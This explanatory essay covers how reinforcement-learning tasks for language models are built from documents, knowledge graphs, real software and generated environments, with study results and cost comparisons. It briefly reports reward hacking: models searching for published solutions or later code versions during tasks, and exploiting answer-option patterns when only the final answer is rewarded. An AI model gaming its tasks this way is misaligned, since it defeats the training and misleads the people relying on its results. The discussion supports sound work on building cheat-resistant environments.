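A designer who cannot generate facts can take them from existing text. If the designer finds in one article that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and in another that Warsaw lies on the Vistula, they can ask which river flows through the city where Marie Curie was born. Writing the question takes two sentences and a link between them, while the solver has to know or find both facts. HotpotQA, a set of more than 100,000 questions, typically combines two Wikipedia paragraphs in this way. BrowseComp questions add more conditions, which make the search much longer.

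The stored answer may be wrong because the documents are wrong or out of date, or another answer may satisfy every condition without the writer knowing. Someone has to check for both problems, and in a specialised field only an expert can. VHD-Play avoids these problems because it takes only the setting of its stories from real documents, but for the same reason its environments don't test knowledge of the documents' contents.

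Training on such questions doesn't necessarily require real facts. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions about fictional people, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?". The prompt contained articles about all 25 people in the fictional world. In other runs, they trained models on random arithmetic word problems or logic puzzles. All of these tasks improved the models' answers to real questions when the prompt supplied the relevant Wikipedia paragraphs.

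The gains were partly a matter of format. These are the scores on HotpotQA, which measure the overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1:

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Reward only for marking the answer correctly | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Imitation of solved word problems | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on word problems | 0.48 | 0.67 |

A reward for formatting alone produced more than half of the larger model's gain, while the smaller model gained much more from solving the problems. Kabra and colleagues also found that training on real questions of the same kind worked better than training on fictional ones. The facts were always in the prompt, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to combine facts without learning the facts themselves. With a search tool, the model would also have to find the right paragraphs, and it could not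 find unpublished facts, such as what one company's customers usually order.

### Graphs, software and experts

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "Warsaw – lies on – Vistula". A generator can follow a path through the graph and write a question whose answer is the end point. If every item has ten outgoing links, there are 1,000 three-link paths from each starting point, so longer paths give many more questions from the same facts.

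The path also records the intermediate answers. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) describes training a model first on the graph's facts, by supervised fine-tuning, and then using GRPO to teach it to combine them. It cites evidence that models learn to combine facts better when the reward covers agreement with the path as well as the final answer. If only the answer is rewarded, a model can succeed by exploiting patterns in the answer options. But a reward for following the path may penalise a valid route that is missing from the graph.

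Real software can supply a task with behaviour as well as facts. A coding task's designer needn't invent a program, since the repository already contains one, often with tests. Companies such as Benchling, Shopify and Stripe have formed partnerships with AI laboratories, and Barber and Denain point out that a product's maker understands its interface and unusual cases better than anyone. A hastily made copy may get those cases wrong. One laboratory researcher told them that what everyone does is "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful."

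The Loong project shows how much checking this kind of borrowing takes. In *Loong*, Huang, Rishabh and colleagues (2025) assembled 8,729 questions in 12 fields, with code that computes the answer wherever they had it. Most came from existing collections, including 3,076 in chemistry and 1,611 in mathematics. They also made questions from examples in software documentation. The network library networkx has 896 functions for analysing graphs, 370 of them with a usage example. One example checks whether four points joined in a ring form a "3-regular" graph, meaning that every point has exactly three connections. A language model turned the code into a question in plain English, and running the code gives the answer, which is no. After Huang and colleagues removed examples with random or multiple outputs and checked the rest by hand, 178 questions remained.

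Huang and colleagues started with 1,192 medical questions, each based on a patient's notes and a standard clinical calculator. A language model wrote code for each question, and 916 remained after they discarded those whose code failed or disagreed with the recorded answer. Because every question has a formula behind it, the set leaves out most of what a doctor has to judge. Computational biology yielded only 51 questions. They call the whole collection human-vetted, although the filters they describe in several fields are programs and language models.

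They then had GPT-4.1-mini write new physics questions, with code to answer them. When it imitated the existing questions, 93.9% passed an automatic check, and the model DeepSeek-R1 solved 93.2% of them. When it tried to make the questions harder, only 56.2% passed, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 70.3%. Some of the added difficulty may therefore come from faulty questions. Huang and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, so there is no evidence yet of what a model would gain from it.

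| Source | What the designer borrows | What still needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | facts and natural wording | whether the source is right and the answer unique |
| Knowledge graphs | facts and the links between them | missing, outdated or misleading links |
| Real software | behaviour, and often tests | realistic tasks and a verifier that resists cheating |
| A language model | patterns from the text it trained on | whether the invented details are true |

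### What environment builders report

The people Barber and Denain interviewed spend much of their effort on that last column. One founder said that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at a newer lab described a worry that contractors were having language models write the tasks. Another founder thought that domain knowledge and prompting skill mattered more than machine learning experience for people who write tasks.

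They named cheating as the main threat to quality. A model may search for a published solution or look up later versions of the code it is supposed to repair, and closing such gaps takes many revisions. People also need to check how difficult the tasks are. If a model never solves a task, the task may be impossible, and one founder would trust it only after a second expert had solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since those at 0% can become learnable later. The same interviewee suggested dropping a task when the model solves it about 70% of the time.

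Prices reflect this labour. A complex software task occasionally costs $20,000, ten times the top of the usual range. Simple website replicas cost about $20,000 each. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five, and contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is small compared with the $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

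The interviewees saw the strongest growth in coding and office work, such as updating customer records or filing expenses. Some thought demand for mathematics was shrinking, and one founder said mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well. Several of these people sell environments, so their forecasts of demand also promote their products. Their complaints about quality control are more credible because they are admitting a weakness in what they sell.

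### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

Mechanize also sells environments, and its founders make the most explicit case for expensive ones. Erdil and colleagues' figure of $2,400 of computing per task, at $15 per million tokens, was a forecast for longer rollouts. They thought that much computing would justify spending a few thousand dollars on each task. In August 2025, rollouts on frontier tasks took about 100,000 tokens, a fifth of the forecast length, and they already considered it inefficient to spend much less than $500 on a task. They argue that tasks and computing are complements, so it makes little sense to save $2,000 on a task if doing so wastes $2,400 of training.

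How much better does the expensive task have to be? Suppose a hand-made task costs $2,000 and a generated one costs almost nothing. With a fixed budget, the laboratory can train on more tasks if it uses generated ones, so the hand-made task has to teach more to be worth its price:

| Tokens per rollout | Computing per task | How much more a $2,000 task must teach |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $96 | 22 times as much |
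| 100,000 | $480 | 5.2 times as much |
| 500,000 | $2,400 | 1.8 times as much |

The argument is therefore strong for long tasks and weak for short ones. It also depends on the price of computing. Erdil and colleagues use the price a laboratory charges its customers, because the laboratory could sell the same capacity. If the true cost is a third of that, the hand-made task in the last row has to teach 3.5 times as much. But the table overstates the value of generated tasks, because it assumes that each one is as useful as the last, and generators of a single kind of problem soon run out of new things to teach.

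*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that tasks can be generated automatically. Its system, SynthAgent, used a large language model to write 15,096 office and technical tasks, each with its own imaginary tools. A smaller model simulates the user and generates the tools' responses, keeping a record so that the same call always gets the same response. Writing each task took about 25,000 tokens, which would cost 38 cents at the price Erdil and colleagues use.

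The system also hides information. It rewrites a detailed instruction as a vague complaint, such as a checkout page that keeps failing, and gives the missing details only to the simulated user. The agent has to ask for them. Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on these tasks and about 4,000 mathematics and search problems, then tested it on simulated customer service in three industries and on BFCL, a benchmark of tool use. The scores are percentages:

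| Training | Airline | Telecom | Retail | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Mathematics and search problems only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| With tool tasks, nothing hidden | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| With tool tasks and hidden details | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

The generated tool tasks added little until some details were hidden from the agent. After training on tasks with hidden details, the small model averaged 42.9 across the customer-service tests and BFCL, compared with 36.0 for Qwen3-32B. These benchmarks mainly test whether a model asks the right questions and uses tools correctly, and both are procedures it can practise in an imaginary company.

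Lyu and colleagues add that, according to the technical reports of Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and other leading open models, synthetic data is the core of their agent training. This counts against the prediction that laboratories would abandon cheap generated tasks, at least for developers of open models. Sellers also have interests on both sides of this question, since Openhagen licenses generated environments.

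*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a sceptical blog post, describes a more hopeful version of Mechanize's view, in which earlier increases in reinforcement learning used poor environments because companies couldn't find enough good ones quickly, so better environments should bring a jump in performance. Testing this would require training the same model on hand-made and on generated tasks with the same total budget, including the cost of the tasks. The closest published comparison is between RLVE's generated problems and the expensive DeepMath collection, and the generated problems gave slightly better results. But those problems were in mathematics and logic, where a program can compute the right answer. If a generator invents a drug interaction, the reward teaches the model something false, so the task does harm even if it costs only 38 cents.
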